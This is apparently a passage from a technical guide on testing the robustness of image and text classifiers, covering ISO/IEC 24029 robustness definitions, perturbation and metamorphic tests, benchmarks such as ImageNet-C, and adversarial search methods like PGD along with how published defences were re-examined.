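Local robustness at one image says nothing about the next image, so testers would prefer a claim about all inputs. The obvious candidate is

for every *x* and *x′* with distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, *F*(*x*) = *F*(*x′*)

Izza and Marques-Silva prove that if a classifier with real-valued inputs gives the same answer to any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives the same answer to every input, however small ε is. For example, a photo of a 30 sign can be turned into a photo of an 80 sign in 100 equal steps, with no pixel changing by more than 0.01 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.01, each image must get the same answer as the one before it, so a model that labels the first photo "30" must also label the last one "30". The same argument applies to any two images, so the model must give every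 image the same answer.

Izza and Marques-Silva give an example with a single number as input. The training data are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. A standard learning program found a rule that classifies all five correctly and switches class at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 from the switch. For any ε smaller than that, the model is locally robust at all five training points, but at 0.6946 it isn't robust however small ε is.

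Digital images have discrete pixel levels, but this barely helps. With 256 levels per pixel, the claim is true for an ε smaller than one level only because no two different images are within ε of each other. For an ε of one level or more, the earlier argument still applies.

The argument needs a path of intermediate images between a 30 sign and an 80 sign, but no camera would record most blends of the two. If the domain contained only realistic images, and these formed separate clusters, a useful classifier could satisfy the global claim. However, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful images. The clusters may not be separate either, because a distant 30 sign that covers only a few pixels looks much like a distant 80.

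The model above is locally robust at 0.7 for an ε of 0.005, even though it fails at 0.6946. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude that certifying robustness is futile and that any result declaring a network robust must be wrong. The proof rules out generalizing from robustness at some inputs to robustness at all inputs. In its guide, AESIA tells developers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness, and describes global robustness as a guarantee over all possible inputs. Given the proof, a developer of a classifier can follow this advice only by adopting a weaker definition of global robustness.

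### Weaker definitions that can hold

Calling a system robust can mean several things. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of global robustness and called for more work on defining it.

One option is to require that any two inputs within ε of each other produce outputs within δ of each other. This works well when the output is a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, but Izza and Marques-Silva note that it works badly for classes, because a small change in the scores can change the class. If the score for "50" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the score for "80" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, each has moved by only 0.02, but the driver sees a speed limit of 80 instead of 50.

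A limit on how fast scores can change can still guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, if the winning score has a large enough lead. Suppose the system scores an image 7 for "50" and 4 for "80", and neither score can change by more than 10 per unit of distance. Within a distance of 0.1 from the image, the scores can at worst become 6 and 5, so the answer remains "50". Within 0.2, they could become 5 and 6, so there is no guarantee.

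Leino and colleagues use this calculation to build a model with an extra answer, which means "no reliable prediction". Under their definition, two inputs within ε of each other may not get two different ordinary answers, but either may get the extra one. The border between two classes then becomes a strip where the model gives the extra answer. In the example with one number, a strip 0.1 wide around the switch would run from about 0.645 to 0.745, so the model would no longer classify 0.7, which it previously got right. A model that always gives the extra answer also meets the definition, so a claim of this kind needs to include how often the model gives that answer.

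*Beyond Robustness* (2021), a study of tree-based classifiers, notes that testers cannot use this definition to check existing classifiers, because those classifiers were not trained to give the extra answer.

The definition therefore can't be used to tell whether a model already in service is robust. But a developer can add refusal as an extra answer by keeping the classifier's answers in regions where someone has shown it to be stable and refusing everywhere else.

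Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give a definition that works for existing models. They measure confidence as the winning score's lead over the runner-up, and require that no perturbation in the stated range changes the class of any input whose lead is at least δ. The task is to find the smallest δ for which this is true. In one of their examples, the perturbation blackens a 3 × 3 square in the middle of a handwritten digit, and they work out how confident a network must be that the digit is a "2" for the perturbation never to change its answer to "3". A tester can also forbid only the dangerous changes, such as reading a 50 speed sign as 80, which is worse than reading it as 30.

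The value of such a guarantee depends on how many ordinary images have a lead of at least δ. If the smallest δ is 8 and most road images have a lead of 3, the guarantee is true but does not cover most of the images the camera will capture.

### The four properties in ISO/IEC 24029

Keeping the same answer is only one way a system can respond to a change. Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes four properties. The insulin example comes from AESIA, and the other examples come from the standard.

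| Property | What the developer claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The output stays the same | A picture of a car still gets the answer "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees |
| Sensitivity | The output varies only within a stated limit | An insulin pump keeps its doses within the manufacturer's limits when its inputs vary |
| Relevance | The inputs with the most influence are the right ones | The wheels are among the most important pixels for identifying a vehicle |
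| Reachability | Over many steps, the system reaches its goals or avoids failures | A collision avoidance network never brings an aircraft into a collision |

Stability suits classification, and sensitivity suits estimating a quantity. Relevance is closer to explainability and shares its weaknesses. Two networks can rely on different inputs and both be acceptable, so the standard suggests that experts could settle disagreements by voting.

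Unlike the other properties, reachability accounts for small errors that add up over time. A steering system that drifts by 2 cm per second may be within its tolerance at every moment, but it uses up 50 cm of spare lane in 25 seconds. Testing reachability requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each action, and the accuracy of that model limits the accuracy of the result.

A note in the 2022 draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), explains "sensitivity" as responding when a change to the input is informative. In the published version, the note describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs" when the changes are informative. This contradicts both the draft and the ordinary meaning of the word, and is probably an editing mistake. A report should state the permitted variation instead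 of claiming "high sensitivity".

### Inside and outside the domain

The draft of Part 3 also distinguishes in-domain robustness from out-of-distribution robustness. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English are unusual but belong to the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers helps users know what to expect if they try it with Austrian German, but doesn't imply that it was designed for that use.

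The draft also counts familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions as out-of-distribution. Suppose the recogniser gets 90% of words right for men and 96% for women. With equal numbers of each, it scores 93% overall. If 80% of the speakers are men, it scores 91.2%, although its accuracy for each group is unchanged.

Outside its domain, a system should often stop. ISO/IEC's draft allows for systems that achieve robustness by detecting unusual conditions and handing control to a person. To test such a sign-reading system in heavy rain, the tester would measure how often it detects the rain rather than how many signs it reads.

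Unfortunately, writers also use "global" and "local" for this distinction:

| Source | "Local robustness" or "stability" | "Global robustness" or "robustness" |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029, Part 2 | Local: holds around one sample input | Global: holds for all possible inputs |
| Mamalet and colleagues (2021), as cited by Awadid and colleagues | Local: similar inputs within the distribution get equivalent responses | Global: the system works with abnormal or unknown inputs |
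| The car industry's SAE J3016, as cited by Awadid and colleagues | Stability: the output holds under bounded perturbations | Robustness: performance holds under known abnormalities |
| Mattioli and colleagues | Local: one input and its neighbours get the same output | Global: nearby inputs across a data set get outputs that are close |

A supplier who calls a sign reader "globally robust" could therefore mean that they proved a property for every possible image, or that they tested it in snow. AESIA describes stability as the degree to which the output may change "in a controlled manner", which most others call sensitivity. A buyer should ask for the formula or the test procedure.

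### Changing 5% of the words

A claim of robustness depends heavily on the response expected of the system. For example, AESIA's test of a system for detecting false reports replaces 5% of the words at random. The developer's risk analysis found that particular keywords might cause the system to misclassify a report. The worst outcome would be for the system to label a genuine complaint as false, so that nobody deals with it properly. The developer therefore tests equal numbers of genuine and false reports, and takes the replacement words from a broad list of general Spanish vocabulary.

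AESIA calls this a sensitivity test. If the category has to stay the same, it is a stability test in ISO/IEC 24029's terms.

The test assumes that the changes don't affect the correct answer, which is doubtful. Changing 5% of a 200-word report replaces ten words, and if ten of the 200 are essential to the story, the chance of replacing at least one of them is about 41%. If "stole" becomes "returned", for example, the report may no longer describe a theft. Whether a report is false also depends on what happened, and the altered report describes something that didn't happen to anyone, so it may have no correct label. Random replacement also produces sentences that no one would write, which moves the test outside the domain.

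A changed category is therefore not necessarily an error. The test is still a good way to look for the keyword problem if a person reads the reports whose category changed. If replacing "Tuesday" with "table" changes a report from genuine to false, something is wrong with the model. The developer should also count changes from genuine to false, the more important error, separately from changes from false to genuine. With 500 genuine and 500 false reports, and one new version of each report, 20 changes would be a rate of 2%. If 18 of them were from genuine to false, the rate among genuine reports would be 3.6%.

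Perturbations are better when the tester has a reason to expect a particular response. The draft of Part 3 suggests swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding a random web address to the end of a social media post, neither of which should change the output. It also includes a test that adds a positive phrase to the end of a text, which should make a sentiment-detection system more confident that the text is positive, or at least not much less confident.

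### Ignoring changes that matter

That last test checks for the opposite fault, often called excessive invariance, in which a model gives the same answer when the right answer has changed. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) writes the model's answer as *F*(*x*) and the true answer as *c*(*x*). In this notation, instability means that *F* changes while *c* stays the same, and excessive invariance means the reverse. An example is a model that gives the same answer after someone adds the word "not" to a complaint, or after a few strokes turn a 3 on a sign into an 8.

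A stability requirement can cause misclassification if ε, the size of the input changes it covers, is too large. If a picture of an 80 sign lies within ε of a picture of a 30 sign, a model that classifies the 30 correctly and is locally robust there must also classify the 80 as a 30.

Leino and colleagues prove a related limit that a tester can check before training a model. If a model is locally robust at two inputs and gives them different answers, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would need both answers. The distance between the closest test inputs with different correct answers therefore limits how large ε can be. In the example with one number, the closest such pair is 0.4 and 0.7, so ε has to be below 0.15. A switch at 0.55 would have allowed any ε below 0.15, but the learned switch at 0.6946 allows only 0.0054.

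Detecting excessive invariance takes pairs of inputs whose correct answers differ, in addition to the usual pairs whose correct answers are the same. Here are the results for three invented sign readers:

| Reader | Answer changes when it should stay the same | Answer stays the same when it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "50" | 0% | 100% |
| Reader C | 2% | 30% |
| Reader D | 5% | 3% |

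A tester who measured only stability would rank these readers in exactly the wrong order. Reader D changes its answer slightly too often, but Reader C misses almost a third of the changes a driver needs to know about.

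## Testing robustness with altered and shifted inputs

The simplest way to test robustness is to measure a system's performance under normal conditions and under harder ones, then compare the two. Testers can get harder inputs by altering existing data, such as adding artificial rain to a recording of a dry road, or by collecting new data, such as recording a drive in real rain. Altering data is much cheaper, so it is important to know how well the results predict performance on real data.

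Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 describes tests with both altered and shifted inputs. Voting on it closed in April 2026, but the ISO/IEC catalogue still lists it as a draft, so its requirements may change.

### Running a performance-drop test

The test starts from the operational design domain. An engineer breaks the stated conditions down into weather, lighting, road and other conditions, until each item is something that can alter an input. ISO/IEC's draft calls this a top-down process. For the invented sign reader, rain up to 10 mm per hour means drops on the lens and lower contrast, night means darkness and sensor noise, and speeds up to 130 km/h mean motion blur. The domain covers only undamaged signs, so bent ones are outside it. The draft also describes a bottom-up process, which starts from failures in the field and can reveal perturbations that nobody thought of, but a company releasing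 its first product has few records of such failures.

Each perturbation needs several levels of severity, and the highest should match the limit of the domain. Engineers can calculate some of these levels. For motion blur, a car at 130 km/h moves 36 cm during a 0.01-second exposure, and engineers can use that distance and the camera's geometry to work out the length of the blur in the image. Rain is harder because the domain limit is in millimetres per hour, while the software that simulates rain has settings for the size and number of drops. Someone has to film real rain next to a rain gauge and adjust the settings until the simulated images match. Without that comparison, testers wouldn't know whether the highest level represents 3 mm per hour or 30.

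The draft requires separate tests of each perturbation where possible, and further tests of "meaningful combinations". Six perturbations with four levels each need only 24 separate tests, but there are 15,625 ways to combine them, so the engineer should pick the ones that occur together on real roads, such as rain and darkness.

The company must also decide how large a drop is acceptable. The draft allows it to measure performance under normal conditions before setting this threshold, but not to see the robustness results first. Suppose the company takes 2,000 recorded sign passes from dry roads in daylight and alters them:

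| Condition | Passes with the correct limit | Drop | Largest drop allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98% | | | |
| Light artificial rain | 97% | 1 point | 2 points | Pass |
| Heavier artificial rain | 94% | 4 points | 5 points | Pass |
| Artificial darkness | 95% | 3 points | 5 points | Pass |
| Heavier rain and darkness | 83% | 15 points | 8 points | Fail |

Rain and darkness together cause a 14-point drop, twice the 7 points obtained by adding their separate effects. Testing each condition separately did not reveal this larger drop.

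Altered data have a statistical advantage because each altered pass can be compared with its unaltered version, in what the draft calls a minimal pair. Suppose that in a test of 2,000 passes, heavier rain makes the reader fail on 84 that it previously got right and succeed on 4 that it previously got wrong. Its score drops by 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9 points. Two unrelated sets of 2,000 passes with the same scores would give a margin of ±1.2 points. They would also leave the cause of the drop uncertain, because recordings from rainy days may differ in roads and traffic as well as weather.

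Under the draft's rule, a system is robust to a perturbation if its score drops by less than the threshold. This is not enough for a release, because a poor reader that falls from 60% to 59% would pass. The company's own reader, at 94% in heavier rain, also meets this rule but misses the 95% that the company required in rain. A tester should therefore set both a largest drop and a lowest acceptable score.

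Developers often reduce a tested model's numerical precision so that it can run on a small chip in the car. The draft recommends checking that the model still meets its robustness thresholds after this change.

### Tests that need no labels

Metamorphic tests, such as AESIA's word-replacement test, appear in ISO/IEC's draft as a targeted assessment. The tester states how the system should respond to a change, applies the change to many inputs, and calculates the share of inputs for which the system does not respond as stated. The system passes if this share is below a threshold the tester set beforehand.

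The draft's example is CheckList, a method for testing language-processing software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. A program alters a broad set of sentences using templates, other data or another AI system. The previous section's tests with typing errors, web addresses and positive phrases work this way. One rule for altering sentences can cover thousands of them, so the main effort is in thinking of good rules.

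| | Performance-drop test | Metamorphic test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs with correct answers | Any inputs from the domain |
| What counts against the system | Accuracy falls after the change | The output breaks the stated rule |
| Metric | Difference between two scores | Share of inputs that break the rule |
| What it misses | Errors that cancel out, when a change corrects as many answers as it spoils | Answers that are wrong both before and after |

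Video suits metamorphic testing well, because a sign rarely changes between one frame and the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test of this kind from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They turned each photograph into short sequences in which it slowly tilts, brightens, shifts or changes size. Their metric is the flip probability:

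Flip probability = changes of answer between neighbouring frames / pairs of neighbouring frames

When the images slowly changed size, the predictions of ResNet-18, a widely used network, changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. That is between four and five changes over 30 frames, although a person would see the same object throughout.

The two kinds of test can rank models differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network, made one network more accurate on damaged images but less stable under slight changes. A company that has labels for some of its recordings should therefore run both tests, using the metamorphic one to look for faults in the many recordings without labels.

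### How a summary can hide a collapse

Testing five levels of severity produces five scores, and people often want one. A common summary is the normalised area under the curve. The tester plots the score against severity, measures the area below the line, and divides by the width of the plot. Suppose a model scores 0.96 without blur and 0.94, 0.88, 0.70 and 0.40 as the blur increases in equal steps. The first and last scores count half, because each borders only one step:

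(0.96/2 + 0.94 + 0.88 + 0.70 + 0.40/2) / 4 = 0.80

A model with a mediocre score of 0.80 at every blur level can have the same area under the curve as a model that is excellent in mild blur and useless in strong blur. A threshold of 0.75 on that area would pass both.

The area also gives every level of blur about the same importance, though the levels are rarely equally common in real conditions. If 70% of images have no blur and 20%, 7%, 2% and 1% have the four levels of blur, from mildest to strongest, the first model would be right 94% of the time and the second still 80%. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to common corruptions, such as noise or fog, as an average weighted by how often each one occurs in the real world. But their benchmark counts all corruptions equally, presumably because nobody knows the true frequencies for photographs in general. A company that uses its model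 in a defined domain can estimate the frequencies for that domain.

A frequency-weighted average can still hide a rare disaster, so the tester also needs to report the worst results. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, uses 133 altered settings and warns that mean accuracy can mask failures at particular severities. Two of its metrics are easy to adopt:

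- The worst-case drop is the largest fall in accuracy across all settings.
- The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which accuracy falls by more than a tenth of its original value.

The first model in the blur example has a worst-case drop of 56 points and fails severely at two of the four blur settings. The model that scores a constant 0.80 has no drop. Taking the worst result among settings the tester chose is a much weaker test than searching for the inputs most likely to cause failure.

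### ImageNet-C and the second ImageNet test set

Two experiments from 2019 shaped this kind of testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital damage such as heavy compression. Because some corruptions are much harder than others, they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

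Corruption error = model's error rates, summed over five severities / AlexNet's error rates, summed over five severities

ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of the original images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its corruption error averaged 76.7%, so it also made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. It improved more on brightness changes, with a corruption error of 57%, than on frosted-glass blur, with 89%.

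A second version of the formula first subtracts each model's errors on the original images, so it compares how much the two models deteriorate. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. It did better on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of new designs had barely changed robustness itself.

They also set a rule, which testers still need, that researchers should not train a model on the corruptions in the test and should say so if they do. They supplied four extra corruptions so that developers could adjust their models without breaking this rule.

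In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on new, unaltered photographs. To make the new test set as similar to the original as possible, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to select them using nearly the same instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

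Later models gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If, as some suspected, researchers had used the old test set so often that their models had become fitted to it, later models should have gained less on the new images. This is evidence against the worst kind of overfitting, although Recht and colleagues note that the comparison would not reveal an equal loss for every model.

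The way the images were selected mattered much more. At least ten workers had judged whether each photograph showed its category, and Recht and colleagues built three test sets using different rules for how many had to agree:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the agreement on the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
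| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement available | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the careful matching in the first row was biased. Agreement among ten workers is a noisy measure, so some photographs look clearer than they are by chance. After collecting more votes and correcting for this, they estimated that about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

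The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models fail on ordinary new images, but strong evidence that small choices in collecting data can change a result by many points. Similarly, if staff discard recordings in which they can hardly see the sign, the sign reader's score in real rain will rise without any change to the camera.

### Newer models and unfamiliar damage

ImageNet-C has become a poorer test of robustness because developers now train vision models on huge collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression. Models from the 2010s learned mostly from clean photographs, so blurred test images were unlike their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C may now show only that a model was trained on similarly corrupted images.

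They designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web and tested 58 models on them, using 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. The table gives results for one large model that had learned from two billion web images, before and after extra training on the same distortions:

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Squares of altered brightness | 88.2% | 97.8% |
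| Shifted strips and colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers from other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The "before" column shows that a system can score almost perfectly on clean images and still fail badly on unfamiliar ones. The "after" column shows that the distorted images still contained enough information to recognise most objects. It also shows that training can easily inflate a robustness score. If a supplier trained the sign reader on the same artificial raindrops that the tester uses, a good result is little evidence that it can read signs in other rain.

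Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, although people did better on the most severe vertical lines. Models and people often failed on different images, so a tester can't assume that a model will handle every image a person can read. The study predates today's strongest models, which may well score higher. Its distortions, such as turning an image into a mosaic, are also deliberately unrealistic.

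### Does artificial damage predict real conditions?

For driving, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two directly. They studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had learned from the same set of street images, Cityscapes. The researchers scored them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity, and on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores were correlated, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

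| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reaches the same conclusion but uses the same two sets of images, so it adds little independent support.

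The overall figure is less useful to a tester than it looks. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name doesn't show which real condition it predicts. None of the 15 corruptions is rain, the sign reader's main problem, so the study has no direct evidence about it. A correlation also doesn't measure how well the models do, only how they compare with each other. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial scores would be much too high as forecasts.

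*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and larger study, reached a much more negative conclusion. It tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and separated robustness from general accuracy, because a more accurate model tends to do better on every test. In its example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on harder images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the harder images, but its accuracy has fallen almost three times as much.

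Their solution is to compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

Effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the standard test

Researchers calculate the expected accuracy by fitting a line to the results of ordinary models. For the new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues fitted the line new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points. A model that scores 80% on the old set should therefore score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

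Taori and colleagues found that average accuracy on artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new ImageNet set. For accuracy on adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05. Most methods for making models robust gave no benefit on real shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even the best model only reduced its accuracy drop from the expected 8.6 percentage points to 7.5.

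These results don't contradict those for driving, because the two studies measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, in which general accuracy pushes both results up together. Four invented sign readers show how much this can matter:

| Reader | Dry | Artificial rain | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| F | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| G | 95% | 86% | 80% |
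| H | 95% | 90% | 78% |

The readers' scores in artificial and real rain have a correlation of 0.94. The artificial test correctly identified the more accurate readers overall, but the dry test had already done so. A company that relied on artificial rain to choose between G and H, which are equally good on dry roads, would pick the wrong one. The same is true of E and F.

Ordinary accuracy isn't always a good guide to robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which the accuracy and robustness of models that combine images and text were only weakly correlated. Testing robustness separately is therefore more informative for such models.

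The figure of 0.24 is also limited evidence about rain. The new ImageNet set contains ordinary photographs, and there is no strong reason to expect a model that copes with noise to do better on them. Few models differed from the expected accuracy by more than two points, and chance alone could move a score by about one, so there was little real variation to predict. Taori and colleagues found that some individual corruptions predicted real shifts better than the average did, though none did so consistently. They also report that one method of training models on artificially transformed images raised effective robustness by 11.2 points on pictures such as paintings and sculptures. Artificial changes can therefore help with real ones, but the benefit has to be shown for each case.

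### If only artificial data are available

A company that can't yet record in real rain should still run a test with artificial rain, because if people can easily read the altered signs and the sign-reading system can't, the system probably has a weakness. The tester should look at a sample of the failures, since the software that adds the rain may have left marks that real rain wouldn't produce.

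Doing well on artificially altered inputs is weaker evidence than doing badly, because the system may still do worse on real ones. In the invented case, the reader was right on 94% of passes in heavier artificial rain, but on only 88% of the 800 real passes in heavier rain. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Either the artificial rain was too mild, or the rainy recordings were also harder in other ways, such as having more traffic. A company with only the artificial result would have expected half as many errors as drivers would see.

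A partial set of real recordings can reveal such a gap. With 300 real passes, a score of 88% has a margin of about 4 points either way, which is usually precise enough to show that 94% was too optimistic. The company could then adjust the artificial rain until its results match the real ones, and use it for combinations that are hard to record, such as heavy rain at night on a fast road. It should check the match on new recordings, because its engineers will have fitted the artificial rain to the old ones.

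Without real recordings, the company can claim only that the reader withstands artificial drops of a stated size and number. The operational design domain specifies rain in millimetres per hour, and adding more artificial images would not show that the drops correspond to those rates.

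## Testing robustness with inputs chosen to cause failure

A system can give correct answers after thousands of random changes to its input and still fail on a change chosen to cause an error. For example, an invented model decides between "50" and "80" by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by +1 or −1 and adding the results. On one image "50" leads by 20, and each pixel may change by up to 0.01. If every pixel moves up or down by that amount at random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the lead by about 1, so no feasible number of random tests would reverse the answer. If someone instead moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the lead, the full change reduces it by 100, and slightly more than a fifth of that change is enough to reverse the answer.

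A model's average result under random changes does not limit how bad its worst result can be. If a model makes no errors on a million randomly changed inputs, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in a million such changes cause an error, but an attacker needs to find only one that does.

### Searching for the worst permitted change

An adversarial test replaces random sampling with a search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

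max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)

Here *x* is the input, *y* the right answer, θ the model's parameters and *S* the set of permitted changes. The loss *L* rises as the model's output moves further from the right answer. The experiment that first revealed adversarial examples searched for the smallest harmful change. Searching for the most harmful change within a fixed size limit suits a test with a pass mark better, because the tester can set the limit in advance.

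The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient is a list of slopes, one per pixel, which give the effect on the loss of making that pixel slightly brighter. PGD works as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the limits.
2. Calculate the gradient.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left the limits to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
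5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model errs or the planned number of steps runs out.

An invented image with two pixels, A and B, shows the method at work. Each pixel may change by up to 10 brightness levels, the step is 5 levels, and *a* and *b* are the changes so far. The right answer's lead over the wrong one is

lead = 12 − *a* − 0.2*b* + 0.05*ab*

Lowering the lead raises the loss, and the model errs once the lead is negative.

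| Step | Effect on the lead of brightening A | Effect of brightening B | Move | Changes (*a*, *b*) after projection | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (0, 0) | 12 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.2 | A up, B up | (5, 5) | 7.25 |
| 2 | −0.75 | +0.05 | A up, B down | (10, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.3 | A up, B down | (10, −5) | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.25 | +0.3 | A up, B down | (10, −10) | −1 |

Only about 0.3% of random changes within these limits would cause an error. A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), would not find one. It takes a single full-sized step from the starting point to (10, 10), where the lead is still 5. FGSM fails because the direction in which changing B reduces the lead reverses once A has risen by more than 4.

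In the draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/IEC counts adversarial robustness as part of in-domain robustness and suggests measuring it as the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. The draft lists both FGSM and PGD as suitable methods, so a tester could choose FGSM, the weaker of the two, and pass the two-pixel model.

PGD can also get stuck before it reaches the highest loss, so testers restart it from several random points. When Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images, the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

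### With and without access to the model

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs the gradient, which a tester can calculate only with access to the model's internals. Testing with this access is called white-box testing. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The tester can try many small changes to an input and keep those that bring the model closer to an error, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the real one.

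The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 46% of images correctly under white-box attack and 64% under attacks built on other models. If a supplier keeps the sign reader's model secret, an outside assessor may therefore report higher accuracy than the supplier's own engineers would. Secrecy is a weak defence for a product that anyone can buy and take apart, so the white-box figure is the safer basis for a release decision.

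### Why a failed attack proves little

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can. An attack may fail only because its search was poor. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every attack tried, is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. Lower limits need mathematical proofs, which the next section covers.

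Changing a model can make the search fail without making the model more robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one such change. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant leaves every answer the same, but it pushes the winning probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. For one published model, dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again.

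Athalye and colleagues called this effect "obfuscated gradients". Some defences cause it by including an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding, while others add randomness or a very long chain of calculations. Many of the first kind clean up the image before classifying it. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, an attacker can run the full defence forwards but calculate the gradient as if cleaning left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

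Two re-examinations showed how often published defences had this kind of problem:

| | Defences examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | 9 | 7 relied on obfuscated gradients, of which 6 failed completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13 | All 13 were much less robust than reported |

The nine defences were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. The two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both trained the model on adversarial examples.

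Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. By 2020 they did this for nearly all new defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques. They had picked the thirteen for variety, so the result doesn't show that every defence fails. But they chose them before knowing the outcomes, and the developers of twelve accepted the findings, while the thirteenth team did not reply. The result is strong evidence that developers are poor judges of their own defences, even when they try to attack them.

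Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- A larger permitted change doesn't raise the success rate.
- The model still gets some images right when the permitted change is unlimited.

The last indicator is the easiest to check, because an attacker who can change an image without limit could replace a picture of a 50 speed-limit sign with one of an 80 sign.

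### AutoAttack and RobustBench

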